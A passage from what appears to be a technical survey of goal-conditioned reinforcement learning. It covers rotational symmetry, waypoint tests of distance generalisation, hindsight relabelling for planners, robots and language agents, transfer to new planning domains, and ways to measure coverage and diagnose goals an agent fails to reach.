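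$$\pi^*(\rho s, \rho g) = \rho\,\pi^*(s,g) \qquad\qquad Q^*(\rho s, \rho a, \rho g) = Q^*(s,a,g)$$

These equations hold if rotating the state, action and next state together leaves the transition probability unchanged, so that $p(\rho s' \mid \rho s, \rho a) = p(s' \mid s,a)$, and rotating the state, action and goal together leaves the reward unchanged.

Tangri and colleagues use eight rotations, 45 degrees apart. Their critic's embeddings consist of groups of eight numbers, and turning the scene by 45 degrees shifts the numbers in each group by one place, with the last moving to the front. The embedding of the state and action shifts together with that of the goal, so their inner product stays the same. With groups of four, for example, $(1,0,2,0)$ and $(3,1,1,0)$ have the inner product 5, and so do the shifted groups $(0,1,0,2)$ and $(0,3,1,1)$. When the scene rotates, the policy network's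 action rotates with it.

The researchers trained agents to push a box, or to pick it up and place it, with goals in only one quadrant of the workspace, then tested them on goals drawn from the whole workspace. The agent with built-in symmetry succeeded more often than ordinary contrastive RL, and its results varied less between runs. Both did worse than agents that had practised everywhere. About a quarter of the test goals lay in the practised quadrant, so the average success rates probably overstate how well both agents did in the new quadrants. Each method also had only three or four runs.

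Symmetry helps because rotating the practised quadrant by quarter turns gives the other three, so each practised trip also trains the policy for its three rotated copies. Symmetry also reduces the amount of data needed more generally. With five recorded demonstrations of moving the gripper to a point, the symmetric agent succeeded in 90% of attempts and the ordinary one in 57%. With ten, the rates were 97% and 90%.

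A false symmetry would mislead the agent. Suppose a post stands to the left of the centre and the network doesn't receive the post's position. An agent that has learned to push right will push left in the same way, straight into the post. More practice on the left can't fully correct this, because the network has to give matching actions in both directions, so any detour it learns for the left will also appear on the right. Adding the post's position to the input restores the symmetry, because rotating the scene now rotates the post too. But pushing left is then equivalent to pushing right with a post on the right, which the agent may never have practised.

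Small violations of the symmetry seem to matter less. In tests with images, the camera viewed the table at a slight angle, so rotating the scene didn't exactly rotate the picture, but the symmetric network still did better. It helped less in a bin task where the goals hardly varied in position, and one version of ordinary contrastive RL did best there.

### Testing by distance, with and without waypoints

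An agent that fails at distant goals may have poor near skills, a gap in its experience, or near skills that don't carry over. A designer who has a map or a simulator can tell these apart with a test based on the waypoint experiments of Myers and Zhou:

1. Group start-goal pairs by the length of the shortest route, doubling the limit each time, for example up to 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps. Straight-line distance would put a goal just behind a wall in the nearest group. Pairs whose routes leave the visited states belong in a separate group.
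2. Command each goal directly and record the success rate for each group.
3. Repeat the test with the same pairs and time limit, but command a series of waypoints along a shortest route, each within the distance the agent has practised.

Myers and colleagues instead gave the agent a goal near the midpoint of the remaining route and chose a new one at every step. This directly tests a single doubling of the practised distance. But on a 32-step trip, the first midpoint is 16 steps away, which is still too far for an agent that has practised only 4-step trips.

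| Near goals | Distant goals, direct | Distant goals, with waypoints | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Near skills carry over to distant goals |
| High | Low | High | Near skills are sound but the policy is not planning-invariant |
| High | Low | Low | Part of the route is unpractised, or small errors add up |
| Low | Low | Low | The agent has not mastered near goals |

If an agent can reach a distant goal only when given waypoints, the designer can keep using a planner to supply them or, as SAW does, train the policy to act towards the goal as it would towards a waypoint on the way there. More exploration is unlikely to help much, because the agent can already travel every part of the route.

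If the agent still fails with waypoints, a simple calculation helps to separate the two explanations. An agent that completes 95% of 4-step trips should complete about $0.95^8$, or 66%, of 32-step trips made up of eight such legs, provided failures on different legs are independent. A success rate near 66% suggests ordinary errors are adding up. If the rate is much lower and the failures cluster at one place, such as a doorway, the agent probably lacks practice there. Short trips around that place should then fail too, even though short trips elsewhere succeed.

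Equal scores with and without waypoints suggest that a policy generalises to distant goals, but only if its success rate at near goals is high, since a random policy also gets equal scores. If that rate is low, the designer should check how far ahead the relabelled goals were. If many were distant, retraining with nearer ones will show whether the distant goals caused the low success rate.

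## Carrying goal-reaching to new tasks and domains

An agent given a distant goal in a familiar maze still has the same walls, actions and form of goal as in training. Designers often want an agent to cope with larger changes. An agent that has learned to stack ten blocks may have to stack fifty. A robot that can put a cup in a bowl may be told to put a box there, which it never practised. An agent that has learned several puzzles may face another with different rules. The learned policy might work unchanged on the new task. If it doesn't, the way of describing goals may still be useful, or perhaps only the training method, which the designer would have to run again.

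### From small problems to large ones

Classical planning is a convenient setting for testing whether a policy works on larger versions of a task. A planning domain lists the types of action, each with its conditions and effects, and the relations that can hold between objects. A problem in that domain adds particular objects, a starting state and a goal. In the Blocks domain, a state is a set of facts such as "block 2 is on block 3", and the goal is a smaller set of facts that must all be true at the end.

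Ståhlberg and Geffner (2025), in *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL*, compared three ways of relabelling such goals. Suppose the goal is a tower with block 1 on 2, 2 on 3 and 3 on 4, but an episode ends with block 2 on 3 and a separate tower with block 5 on 6 and 6 on 7.

- **Full state:** The substitute goal contains every fact about the final state, including which blocks stand on the table and which have nothing on top.
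- **Subset of the goal:** The substitute goal keeps the parts of the original goal that the episode achieved, here "2 on 3".
- **Facts with variables:** The algorithm replaces the blocks in the original goal with variables and looks for the largest part of the pattern that the final state matches. "X on Y and Y on Z" matches blocks 5, 6 and 7, so the substitute goal is "5 on 6 and 6 on 7".

The version with variables never breaks a connected goal into separate pieces. Two unrelated pairs of blocks would match "X on Y and Z on W" without being part of a tower.

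The critic is a relational graph neural network. It keeps an embedding for each object and updates it using the facts involving that object, so the same weights work for any number of blocks. In the Blocks domain, the agents trained on problems with 2 to 14 blocks and were tested on problems with 20 to 50. The researchers trained ten networks per method and domain, picked the one that did best on medium-sized problems, and tested it on 100 larger ones. At each step, the agent took the highest-valued action that did not lead back to a state it had already visited.

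The tests covered ten domains, five of them in two versions. Relabelling with full states solved 51.0% of the problems, subsets of the goal 82.4%, and facts with variables 78.6%. LAMA, a standard planner that searches for a plan and can backtrack, solved 80.8%. Results varied widely between domains:

| Domain | Full state | Subset of the goal | Facts with variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 98% | 100% | 100% |
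| Visitall (visit every cell of a grid) | 49% | 88% | 100% |
| Spanner | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Childsnack (make sandwiches for children) | 59% | 100% | 56% |
| Delivery (carry packages by truck) | 0% | 11% | 12% |
| Hiking | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Full-state goals probably do worse because they require the agent to match many irrelevant details, as in the robot-arm tasks. A full-state goal can even be harder to reach than the original goal.

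Partial goals also create a curriculum. The algorithm always picks the largest part of the goal that the episode achieved. An untrained agent might stack one pair of blocks by accident, so it first practises one-fact goals. Once it can stack a pair reliably, more of its episodes end with three blocks in a tower, and it starts practising two-fact goals. In Blocks, the average size of the substitute goals and the length of the trajectories both grew during training. With variables, the average size first fell while the agent learned to take towers apart, then rose. Full-state goals were large from the start, and their trajectories grew only slightly longer.

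A goal that consists of only one fact can't be split into smaller goals to practise. In a maze where the goal was a location about 65 steps away, the subset method found nothing to relabel in 120 hours of training. The version with variables replaced "be at this location" with "be at X", which every episode satisfies for some location. It consistently solved all the test mazes.

### Where partial goals failed

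In Delivery, the truck carries one package at a time and has to take all of them to the same place. Random movement occasionally delivers one package but hardly ever two in one episode. The substitute goals therefore almost never included more than one package, and most agents learned to deliver only one. Hiking failed for a similar reason. This is a failure of exploration, because the episodes that would have supplied the next level of the curriculum were too rare.

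In Childsnack, some children can't eat gluten, and an agent that uses up the gluten-free ingredients too early can no longer feed them. By then it has fed some of the other children, so relabelling turns the episode into a success for the smaller goal of feeding those children. The agent gets no data on how to avoid the dead end under the original goal, much as with the pit described earlier. Ståhlberg and Geffner saw the same problem to some extent in Spanner. They attribute the high scores in both domains to choosing the best of ten networks, so the table makes training look more reliable than it was.

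Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, replaced both the agent's exploration and the relabelling. An ordinary agent can continue only from its current state. Their method uses the known rules of the domain to simulate actions, keeps a list of all untried options, and continues from the most promising one, so it can leave a dead end by returning to an earlier state. It also gives dead ends a fixed penalty, so the critic learns to score them poorly.

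This solved the problem in Delivery, although in that comparison the researchers used test problems to help choose among their trained networks. Across the ten domains of a 2023 planning competition, the search-trained policy solved 62.0% of the problems on average, and relabelling with variables solved 61.7%. In Blocks, the search-trained policy learned from problems with at most 29 blocks and solved every test problem, including one with 488. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, it solved 681 of 1,000 problems, while relabelling solved 309. Aichmüller and colleagues point out that relabelling works best when a goal splits into smaller goals, which is not true of every puzzle. Their own method needs a model of the environment, which a robot in an unfamiliar room doesn't have.

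Within a domain, the learned policy can carry over to much larger problems, largely because of how the network represents states and goals. But the network has a separate component for each relation in its domain, so it can't run in a domain with other relations. Only the training method carries over to those domains, and Ståhlberg and Geffner used the same algorithm to train new networks for each one.

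### When the goal is a sentence

If goals are positions or sets of facts, a program can compute the achieved goal from the state. There is no such simple function when goals are sentences. When a robot knocks over a cup while reaching for a box, the episode might be an example of "push the cup", "reach for the box" or nothing useful. A pretrained model that describes videos or text can choose the label, but the policy will also train on any wrong labels. If the model labels a gripper hovering over a mug as having picked it up, the policy learns to hover when told to pick up a mug.

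Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, built checks against such errors into a method for training robots. The policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The underlying algorithm, GRPO, lets the robot attempt the same instruction several times and compares the attempts. Attempt $i$ with reward $R_i$ gets the score

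$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. (The full formula adds a small constant to $\sigma$ to avoid division by zero.) Training makes actions from attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If all eight attempts at "put the green container in the bowl" fail, every score is 0 and the robot learns nothing.

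Suppose the robot put a roll of tape in the bowl in two of those attempts. Judged by the instruction "put the tape in the bowl", the attempts have a mean reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The two successes now score about 1.73 and the other six about $-0.58$, so the policy can learn from the group.

The labelling has two stages. For a group with a low average reward, the method picks one failed attempt at random and gives a vision-language model the video and a list of the objects in the scene. The model first checks whether the gripper visibly touched anything. If not, it outputs "Nothing" and the method discards the label. Otherwise it writes a short instruction that fits what the robot did. In the second stage, the model checks every attempt in the group against this instruction and gives each a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure or 0.5 for uncertain cases. The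 attempts need a shared instruction because GRPO compares their rewards.

The robot acted under a different instruction, so the relabelled data are off-policy. An exact correction would divide each action's probability under the new instruction by its probability under the old one, then multiply these ratios over all the steps so far. At a ratio of 0.94 per step, the product falls below $10^{-12}$ after about 450 steps. Xu and colleagues measured a median product of about $2 \times 10^{-12}$, and a sixth of the products were small enough to be rounded to zero. They therefore use only the ratio for the current step. This introduced some bias but kept training stable, while the exact correction did worse than GRPO without any relabelling.

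#### What the robots learned

In a simulated kitchen, the starting policy never closed a microwave door, and training with GRPO alone left its success rate at zero. With relabelling, the robot practised tasks that its failed attempts had accomplished, such as opening the door or placing a mug inside. It closed the door in 60% of attempts after 60 training steps, and eventually in 94%. When the researchers shuffled the new instructions among the groups and left everything else unchanged, success fell to 0%. The instructions therefore had to match the behaviour, and varied rewards alone were not enough.

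Xu and colleagues also trained policies on four sets of ten tasks whose instructions differed from those in the demonstrations. With relabelling, the policies needed about 6 training steps to match the level GRPO reached after about 30. Removing the list of objects, the "Nothing" answer or the "unsure" answer made performance worse. Using a much smaller labelling model preserved most of the benefit.

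On a physical robot arm, the researchers first trained a policy with 20 demonstrations of each of nine tasks. They then trained it to put the green container in the bowl, which it had never done successfully. After 160 attempts, it succeeded 56% of the time with relabelling and 22% with GRPO alone. The starting policy often grabbed the tape whatever the instruction. With GRPO alone, these attempts count only as failures, while relabelling links the behaviour to the word "tape". The comparison covers only one task, but its result agrees with the simulations.

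The relabelling method worked with three different robot models. There is less evidence that the learned policy generalises to new goals. After training on one set of tasks, the policy trained with relabelling did better than GRPO on five of eight instructions with new tasks and scenes, equally well on two, and worse on one. Practice at putting tape in a bowl probably helps with the green container task because the pretrained model already relates similar instructions. If the two tasks had arbitrary labels, there would be little reason to expect this. Relabelling also helps little when a robot repeats the same useless movement in every attempt, because there is no other behaviour to describe.

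Relabelling only episodes that succeeded at the intended task can reduce description errors. In *CoachSI* (2026), a coach guides a robot through a task with a series of instructions. The method keeps only the successful episodes and replaces the coach's instructions with the original task instruction. This removes the need to guess what the robot accomplished, but the robot must first succeed with the coach's help.

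#### Describing a whole path

A navigation instruction describes a route as well as a destination, so if an agent takes a wrong turn, its path no longer matches the instruction. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) uses a vision-language model to write a new instruction for the path the agent took, with one human-written instruction as a style example. The agent then learns to imitate its own actions under the new instruction. It also learns from an expert that supplies the correct action at each step.

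To limit the effect of bad descriptions, the method weights each one by how well its text matches the images. One part of the weight compares the whole sentence with the average of all the images, and the other checks whether the landmarks in the sentence appear in any of them. Neither part depends on the order of the images, so the weighting can detect when a description mentions a sofa that isn't in the images, but not when it mentions a sofa and a table in the wrong order. Kim and colleagues report competitive results on two navigation benchmarks with fewer expert demonstrations than other methods need.

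### Failed runs of language-model agents

Language models that use websites and software tools also produce many failed runs. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to find a supplier below a certain price. It compares seven suppliers, and the cheapest is just over the limit. The run fails, but it would have succeeded if the task had been to compare the suppliers' prices.

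The pipeline has four stages:

1. A classifier identifies the type and severity of the failure. It discards runs with serious flaws, such as invented observations or contradictory reasoning.
2. An extractor lists what the agent achieved, using only what the websites or tools returned.
3. A language model writes a new request that the run satisfies, and a second model from a different developer judges whether it fits. The first model gets up to three tries.
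4. A program turns the accepted pairs into training examples.

Human annotators checked samples of the accepted labels from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. They rejected 5.9% of the labels judged by one model (about 10 of 169) and 2.9% of those judged by two (about 4 of 137). These samples are too small to show reliably that the second judge helped. The filter was also wasteful, since the annotators considered 39% of a sample of rejected labels valid. Even with two judges, a fallback can admit a label that only the first approved.

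Ding trained four models on 3,000 failed and 500 successful runs from GPT-3.5, which was deliberately chosen as a weak agent. Ding then tested them on 200 WebArena tasks that were not in the training data, and repeated the experiment with separate runs on ToolBench, a benchmark of tasks that require software tools. Adding the relabelled failures raised success rates by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points over training on successful runs alone. For example, a model with 7 billion parameters improved from 17.8% to 26.5% on WebArena and from 61.2% to 72.6% on ToolBench. All of these models perform much worse than the best current ones, which produce fewer failures to learn from.

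Label quality affected the same 7-billion-parameter model's success on WebArena. Without the confidence filter, the share of bad labels rose to 15% and success fell from 26.5% to 22.3%. With random requests attached to the runs, success was 20.4%, still above the 17.8% from successful runs alone, so some of the gain may come from other parts of the pipeline. In the microwave task, by contrast, wrong labels removed all the benefit. The robot had no successes of its own to learn from at first, whereas the language models also trained on 500 good runs.

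Some of what the models learned carried over to other tools. After training only on WebArena runs, the model with relabelled data scored 9.5 points higher on ToolBench than the model trained only on successes. Ding suggests that the models had learned something general about planning, but cautions that the result covers only two benchmarks. Two further rounds of collecting new failures with the trained model raised the success rate only from 26.5% to 27.9% and then to 28.2%, and the pipeline could relabel a smaller share of the failures each time.

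A stricter check is to have the agent attempt the rewritten task. Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025) do this in *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, and about half of the original failures become successes. Their agent stores what it learns as written instructions that it can look up later, rather than changing its weights, so a person can inspect and correct a wrong lesson.

### Domains with new rules

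An agent in a new domain has to work with actions and relations it has never used, even if it receives a complete description of them. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, tested this with a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. They generated 40,000 planning problems across ten domains, solved each problem with a standard planner, and trained the model to write a plan from the domain's rules and the problem. A separate program checked whether each plan obeyed the rules and reached the goal.

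The model produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems in the ten domains, but solved none of 500 problems in two new domains, Rover and Briefcase. Its plans there had the correct syntax and mostly obeyed the conditions for each action, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal.

Three changes to the training did not help:

| Training | Trained domains | Unseen domains |
|---|---|---|
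| Original | 82.9% | 0% |
| Arbitrary symbols instead of meaningful names | 71.4% | 0% |
| Shorter plan format | 72.2% | 0% |
| Shorter format, then reinforcement learning with rewards from the plan checker | 78.1% | 0% |

The new symbols and the shorter format didn't change the problems, but success in the Maintenance domain fell from 98% to 0% with arbitrary symbols, and success in Blocks fell from 90% to 4% with the shorter format. The model evidently relied on details of the text. Reinforcement learning rewarded any valid plan, not only the planner's solution, but this didn't teach the model to plan in new domains either.

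Belcamino and colleagues call the result strong evidence of a gap in their setting, but they don't extend that conclusion to fine-tuning in general. They tested one small model, once per version, on two unseen domains. Ten training domains may be too few for general planning ability to emerge. The arbitrary symbols also changed from problem to problem, so the test can't separate the effect of losing meaning from the effect of losing consistent names.

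The model also had to write out a whole plan with nothing to stop it from looping, whereas Ståhlberg and Geffner's policies could not return to visited states. Such a rule can matter a lot. In a similar Rovers domain, an agent that chose random legal actions, with some protection against revisiting states, solved 5.2% of large problems. The problems were not the same, but the comparison suggests that some of the model's failures in the unseen domains came from how it produced its plans.

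*GADAR* (Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli, 2026) used that random agent as a baseline for a policy designed specifically for new domains. The policy's network receives the domain's rules as a graph and identifies relations and actions by their roles, not their names. In the Gripper domain, picking up a ball makes true a fact that dropping it requires. In Miconic, where an elevator carries passengers, boarding makes true a fact that departing requires. The graph represents both with the same kind of link, so what the network learns about one can apply to the other.

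The policy learned by imitation on seven domains at a time and was tested on the eighth. On large problems in the unseen domain, it solved 22.6% on average, compared with 3.3% for random legal actions. A network with the same architecture that identified relations by name solved none. A version that had the rules but lacked the explicit links and some related information about the goal solved only 0.6%, so the rules alone were not enough. The full version solved 58.3% in domains it had trained on.

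Ignoring names also has a drawback. In Logistics, loading a truck and loading an airplane have the same structure apart from the type of vehicle, so the network may be unable to tell which one is useful. It solved 4.0% of Logistics problems when the domain was unseen and only 2.7% when Logistics was among its training domains, so the main problem there is the representation rather than a failure to transfer.

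*Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) found a similar gap in a model that predicts the results of actions from text embeddings. The correct answer was among the model's top five predictions for 54.6% of queries about new problems in a known domain, but only 6.6% in a new domain, barely above chance. The embeddings grouped states by their wording, which differs between domains even when the structure is the same.

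Much larger models do far better at planning. Corrêa and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found that the newest models matched strong planners on freshly generated problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro remained competitive even when the descriptions contained no meaningful names. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), the smaller Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of problems from four sets, two of which had disguised names. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's failure therefore does not reflect a general limit of language models. But a disguised version of Blocks still has the rules of Blocks, which these models have probably seen many times in training. Success on it shows that a model can plan without familiar names, which is easier than planning under unfamiliar rules.

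## Measuring coverage and finding why a region was missed

An average success rate doesn't show which parts of the goal space an agent missed, or why. Coverage, the share of cells visited at least once, is a useful first measure, but it depends heavily on what counts as a place, how large the cells are and which cells are included in the denominator.

### One agent, many coverage scores

Suppose a room is a 4 by 4 grid of cells, and a wall seals off the right-hand column. The agent can reach the other 12 cells and can push a box to any of them. During training it visits the 9 cells in the first three rows and columns, and pushes the box once, by one cell. It passes through 11 combinations of its own position and the box's, 8 before the push and 3 after it.

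| What counts as a place | Visited | Share of all places | Share of reachable places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's cell | 9 | 9 of 16 (56%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Agent's position in blocks of 2 by 2 cells | 4 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Box's cell | 2 | 2 of 16 (13%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Agent's cell and box's cell together | 11 | 11 of 240 (5%) | 11 of 132 (8%) |

Coverage for the same behaviour ranges from 5% to 100%, depending on how it is measured. If the designer wants the box moved around the room, 17% is the most informative figure.

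It generally makes sense to count visited states in the space of the intended goals. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) deliberately does this in a maze, where two states with the same position but different velocities count as one place, even though the agent receives its velocity as an input. For a robot arm, the object's position usually matters more than the arm's. In the tests of *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (2024), two older methods hardly interacted with the object, and a count of gripper positions could easily have failed to show this. Adding irrelevant dimensions lowers the score needlessly, which is why Bastankhah and colleagues took low coverage of a maze with an irrelevant dimension as a good sign.

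Large cells hide gaps. In the example, the 2 by 2 blocks hide both the unvisited bottom row and the sealed column. Small cells can be too numerous to visit, especially in many dimensions. Yang and colleagues used 50 bins per dimension, which gives 2,500 cells in two dimensions but about 39 trillion in eight. A billion visits could cover at most 0.003% of those. A reasonable size for a cell is the error that the success test allows, since a visit to the cell then means roughly that the agent achieved the goals in it. No cell should straddle a wall. The count is also worth repeating with cells of half and double the size, to check that the ranking of the methods doesn't depend on cell size.

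The denominator should include only reachable goals. If it included all 16 cells, even a perfect explorer would score 75%. On a known map, a search outwards from the start finds the reachable cells if it respects one-way doors and the episode's time limit. *METTA* (2026) divides by the number of traversable cells in its mazes. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) counts only a 60 by 60 square for its simulated ant, which is the furthest the ant could get under the goals of its later tasks.

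Reachability also depends on where the agent starts. In the gridworld with three sealed rooms, episodes start in every room, but the agent can't leave the room it starts in. A single coverage score over all episodes is fine for describing the data, but a test of whether the agent can reach a goal has to start it in the same room as the goal.

For many robots, nobody knows the reachable set. Yang and colleagues could measure how often selectors chose unreachable goals only in two gridworlds, where they knew the set exactly. In their maps of visits, black means either unvisited or unreachable. *Multi-Horizon Future Discovery for Physics-Informed Exploration* (2026) avoids the problem by reporting a raw count of the different physical states visited. This is enough to compare methods in one environment, but not across tasks, because 900 states might be nearly all of the reachable set in one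 task and a small part of it in another. A raw count can also rise because of bad behaviour. In the robot-arm tests, one method pushed and threw the object off the table, where the arm could no longer reach it, and each new position on the floor would have raised the count.

Finally, the designer has to decide which episodes to count. Coverage over the whole of training describes the data, while coverage by the finished policy describes its current habits. An agent may have visited a room early on and never gone back. *METTA* adds a measure of repetition, the Jaccard similarity between the sets of cells $C_e$ and $C_{e+1}$ that the agent visited in consecutive episodes, leaving out the start:

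$$J = \frac{|C_e \cap C_{e+1}|}{|C_e \cup C_{e+1}|}$$

An agent stuck at the wall of the bent corridor visits cells 1 to 6 in every episode, so $J = 1$. High repetition suggests that the agent is stuck if coverage is also low, but not on its own, because an agent that has learned the best route to a fixed goal also repeats itself.

### Why average success hides missing goals

An agent may visit a place without being able to return to it. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) treats an exploring agent's coverage as an approximate upper bound on how well the best corresponding goal-conditioned policy could do. A policy can exceed this bound by generalising to places outside its training data, but trained policies can also fall well short of it. The designer therefore has to command the goals and check whether the policy reaches them.

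A success rate averaged over all goals doesn't show which goals the agent fails to reach. An average of 50% could mean that the agent reaches every goal half the time, or that it always reaches half the goals and never reaches the others. A map of the success rate for each goal distinguishes these cases.

Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, made such maps for agents on an open 8 by 8 grid. The agents moved up, down, left or right, stayed in place if they hit the boundary, and earned a reward only at the goal. A small network estimated the value of each cell for each goal, and the agent moved to the neighbouring cell with the highest value. After 500 training episodes, Dash switched off random actions and tested each agent on all 4,032 pairs of different start and goal cells. No goal was more than 14 steps from any start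 and the time limit was 16 steps, so a perfect agent would have succeeded every time.

Twenty agents that differed only in their random seed succeeded in 44% of these trips on average, but individual success rates ranged from 26% to 67%. Success during training did not predict success in the test. The best agent in the test had succeeded in 39% of its training episodes, while one of the two worst had succeeded in 41%.

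The standard deviation between seeds was 13 percentage points. If two methods vary this much and each has three seeds, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 11 points, so a ten-point gap is little evidence that one method is better. With twenty seeds each, the standard error falls to about 4 points.

Success varied as much across goals as across seeds. One agent reached the goal at (3,4) from every start and the goal at (7,3) from none. It also did badly at (4,3), which is diagonally adjacent to (3,4), so testing only a few goals could easily have missed the problem.

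Commanding neglected goals more often helped little. In another set of runs, 70% of the training goals lay on the edge of the grid, compared with 44% under uniform sampling. Average success in the final test was 46%, and individual agents ranged from 15% to 70%. Success at edge goals rose from 31% to 34%, while success at interior goals fell from 40% to 37%. (These regional figures match the average success during training, not in the final test.)

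### Following every path to its end

Nothing in the final test was random, so Dash could trace each failure exactly. For a fixed goal $g$, the policy picks one action in each state, and that action leads to one next state. Together they define a map $f_g$ from each state to its successor:

$$s_{t+1} = f_g(s_t)$$

A diagram of this map, with one arrow leaving each state, is called a functional graph. The grid has only 64 cells, so an agent that never reaches the goal must eventually revisit a cell and then repeat the same moves. Every path therefore ends at the goal, at a false resting point where the agent pushes against a wall forever, or in a loop that misses the goal. The cells whose paths share an ending form that ending's basin.

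In the bent corridor, when the goal is cell 20, $f_g$ maps each cell from 0 to 5 to the next cell and maps cell 6 to itself. Cell 6 is therefore a false resting point, and its basin includes cells 0 to 6. The success rate from all seven cells is zero, but the graph also shows that the agent gets stuck at cell 6.

Dash found that the cells next to a goal are especially informative. Let $N(g)$ be the set of valid neighbours of $g$. Local goal support is the fraction of them from which the policy steps into the goal:

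$$\text{LGS}(g) = \frac{\left|\{\, s \in N(g) : f_g(s) = g \,\}\right|}{|N(g)|}$$

If local goal support is zero, the agent fails from every other cell, however long the time limit. The agent moves one cell at a time, so it can only enter $g$ from a neighbouring cell, and zero support means that the policy doesn't step into $g$ from any neighbour.

A goal in the bottom-left corner has two neighbours, one above it and one to its right. If the policy goes up from the upper neighbour and right from the right-hand one, support is 0 and all 63 starts fail. If it instead goes left from the right-hand neighbour, support is 1/2 and at least one start succeeds.

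The other 62 starts could still fail or succeed. The agent might loop at the top of the grid and never come near the corner. Or every path might lead to the right-hand neighbour, including the path from the upper neighbour, which could go right, down and then left into the goal. Success would then be 100% with only half the possible support. Even with full support, the agent may fail from distant cells because their paths lead into a loop.

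So only zero support proves anything about the goal as a whole, but low support worked well as a rule of thumb. Dash counted a goal as failing if the agent reached it from fewer than 25% of starts. About half of the 1,280 combinations of agent and goal failed by this measure. The table shows how well two rules identified these failures. Precision is the share of flagged goals that failed, and recall is the share of failing goals that the rule flagged.

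| Flag the goal if support is | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.171 |
| 0.5 or less | 0.921 | 0.929 |

The second rule missed about 47 of roughly 666 failing goals and wrongly flagged about 53 others. It did nearly as well in four variations, which changed the learning rule, the choice of training goals, the grid size or the wall layout. Across these variations, precision ranged from 0.834 to 0.939 and recall from 0.865 to 0.933. Dash compared several thresholds on these same agents, so the chosen threshold may do slightly worse on new agents. The rule takes little compute because it checks at most four cells per goal instead of running the policy from 63 starts.

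The most common failure in the complete graphs was a single false ending that captured at least half the cells. This happened in 54% of all 7,760 graphs from the five settings, and average success in those graphs was 7%. In another 25%, several endings split the grid, and average success was 24%. The goal's own basin held at least three quarters of the cells in only 17%. Dash suggests that these failures may need different remedies but does not test any.

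The evidence covers only small grids without randomness. If the same action can lead from one state to several others, the argument about paths no longer applies as it stands. A robot with continuous joint angles has no short list of neighbouring states to check. The agents also trained very little, with one update per episode and no relabelling, so better-trained agents might fail in other ways.

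### Uneven maps on simulated robots

Success maps can still be useful where nobody can draw the full graph. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, made them for simulated robots in twelve tasks where a fall or a step into a hazard ends the episode. They were correcting an error in contrastive RL. The usual method draws its positive examples from the states before a fall, and gives a trajectory that ends after 10 steps as much weight as one that lasts 500. Their version, Safe-CRL, weights a trajectory with $L$ remaining states by

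$$1 - \gamma^{L}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the weight is 0.10 for 10 steps and 0.99 for 500. A small extra network predicts the average weight for each action. The actor's score includes the logarithm of this prediction, so actions likely to end in a fall score lower.

In a task where a humanoid has to avoid pits arranged around it, the average time spent at the goal rose from 14 to 493 steps per 1,000-step episode. The share of episodes in which the humanoid reached its goal at least once rose from 54% to 68%. Li and colleagues call this share "goal coverage", but it is a success rate and doesn't measure how much of the space the humanoid visited.

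The map for the same task was still uneven. The humanoid reached goals behind and to its right more often than the matching goals behind and to its left, although the two sets are about equally difficult geometrically. The average of 68% doesn't show this difference. Li and colleagues attribute it to uneven exploration, which their correction doesn't change. That is plausible, but a success map alone can't establish it, because the robot may have visited the left side often and learned little from it. A map of training visits would help decide between the two explanations.

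### Four causes of a missing region

A region may be blank on one of these maps because it is unreachable, because the goal selector never commanded it, because the policy did not generalise to it when it was commanded, or because the agent reached it but did not learn to return. The designer can tell which from a map of the environment, the log of commanded goals, the replay buffer and a few test episodes.

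The replay buffer is the quickest place to look. If it contains trajectories from the relevant start into the region, the region is reachable and the agent has found it, so the problem lies in learning. The start matters because the buffer also records visits to a sealed room when an episode begins inside it.

Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, proposed a way to measure this kind of failure. It compares the return of the best experience the agent has collected with the average return of its learned policy, scaled by the progress since the start of training:

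$$\text{gap} = \frac{V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{policy}}}{V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{initial}}}$$

A large gap suggests that learning is the bottleneck, and a small one suggests that exploration is. Berseth tested two standard algorithms on games and simulated robots with ordinary rewards rather than goals, but the same comparison is easy to apply to goals. Suppose one stored trip reaches cell 9 of the corridor, the untrained policy never reaches it, and the trained policy reaches it in 20% of attempts. If the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the gap is $(1 - 0.2)/(1 - 0) = 0.8$.

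On many of the harder tasks, the agent's best experience scored two to three times as high as its learned policy. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game known for difficult exploration, one agent's average score stayed near zero although it had produced many high-scoring episodes. Adding a bonus for novel states raised the scores but also widened the gap between best experience and learned performance. More exploration is therefore a poor first remedy when an agent fails in a region it has already visited.

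Luck and random noise in the policy's actions can both make the gap look larger than it is. To limit the effect of luck in random environments, Berseth replaces the single best episode with the average of the top 5%, but a policy that reaches a goal by chance in one attempt in twenty still has a perfect top 5%. In two simple games, an agent came much closer to its best experience once the action noise was turned off, so test episodes should run both with and without it.

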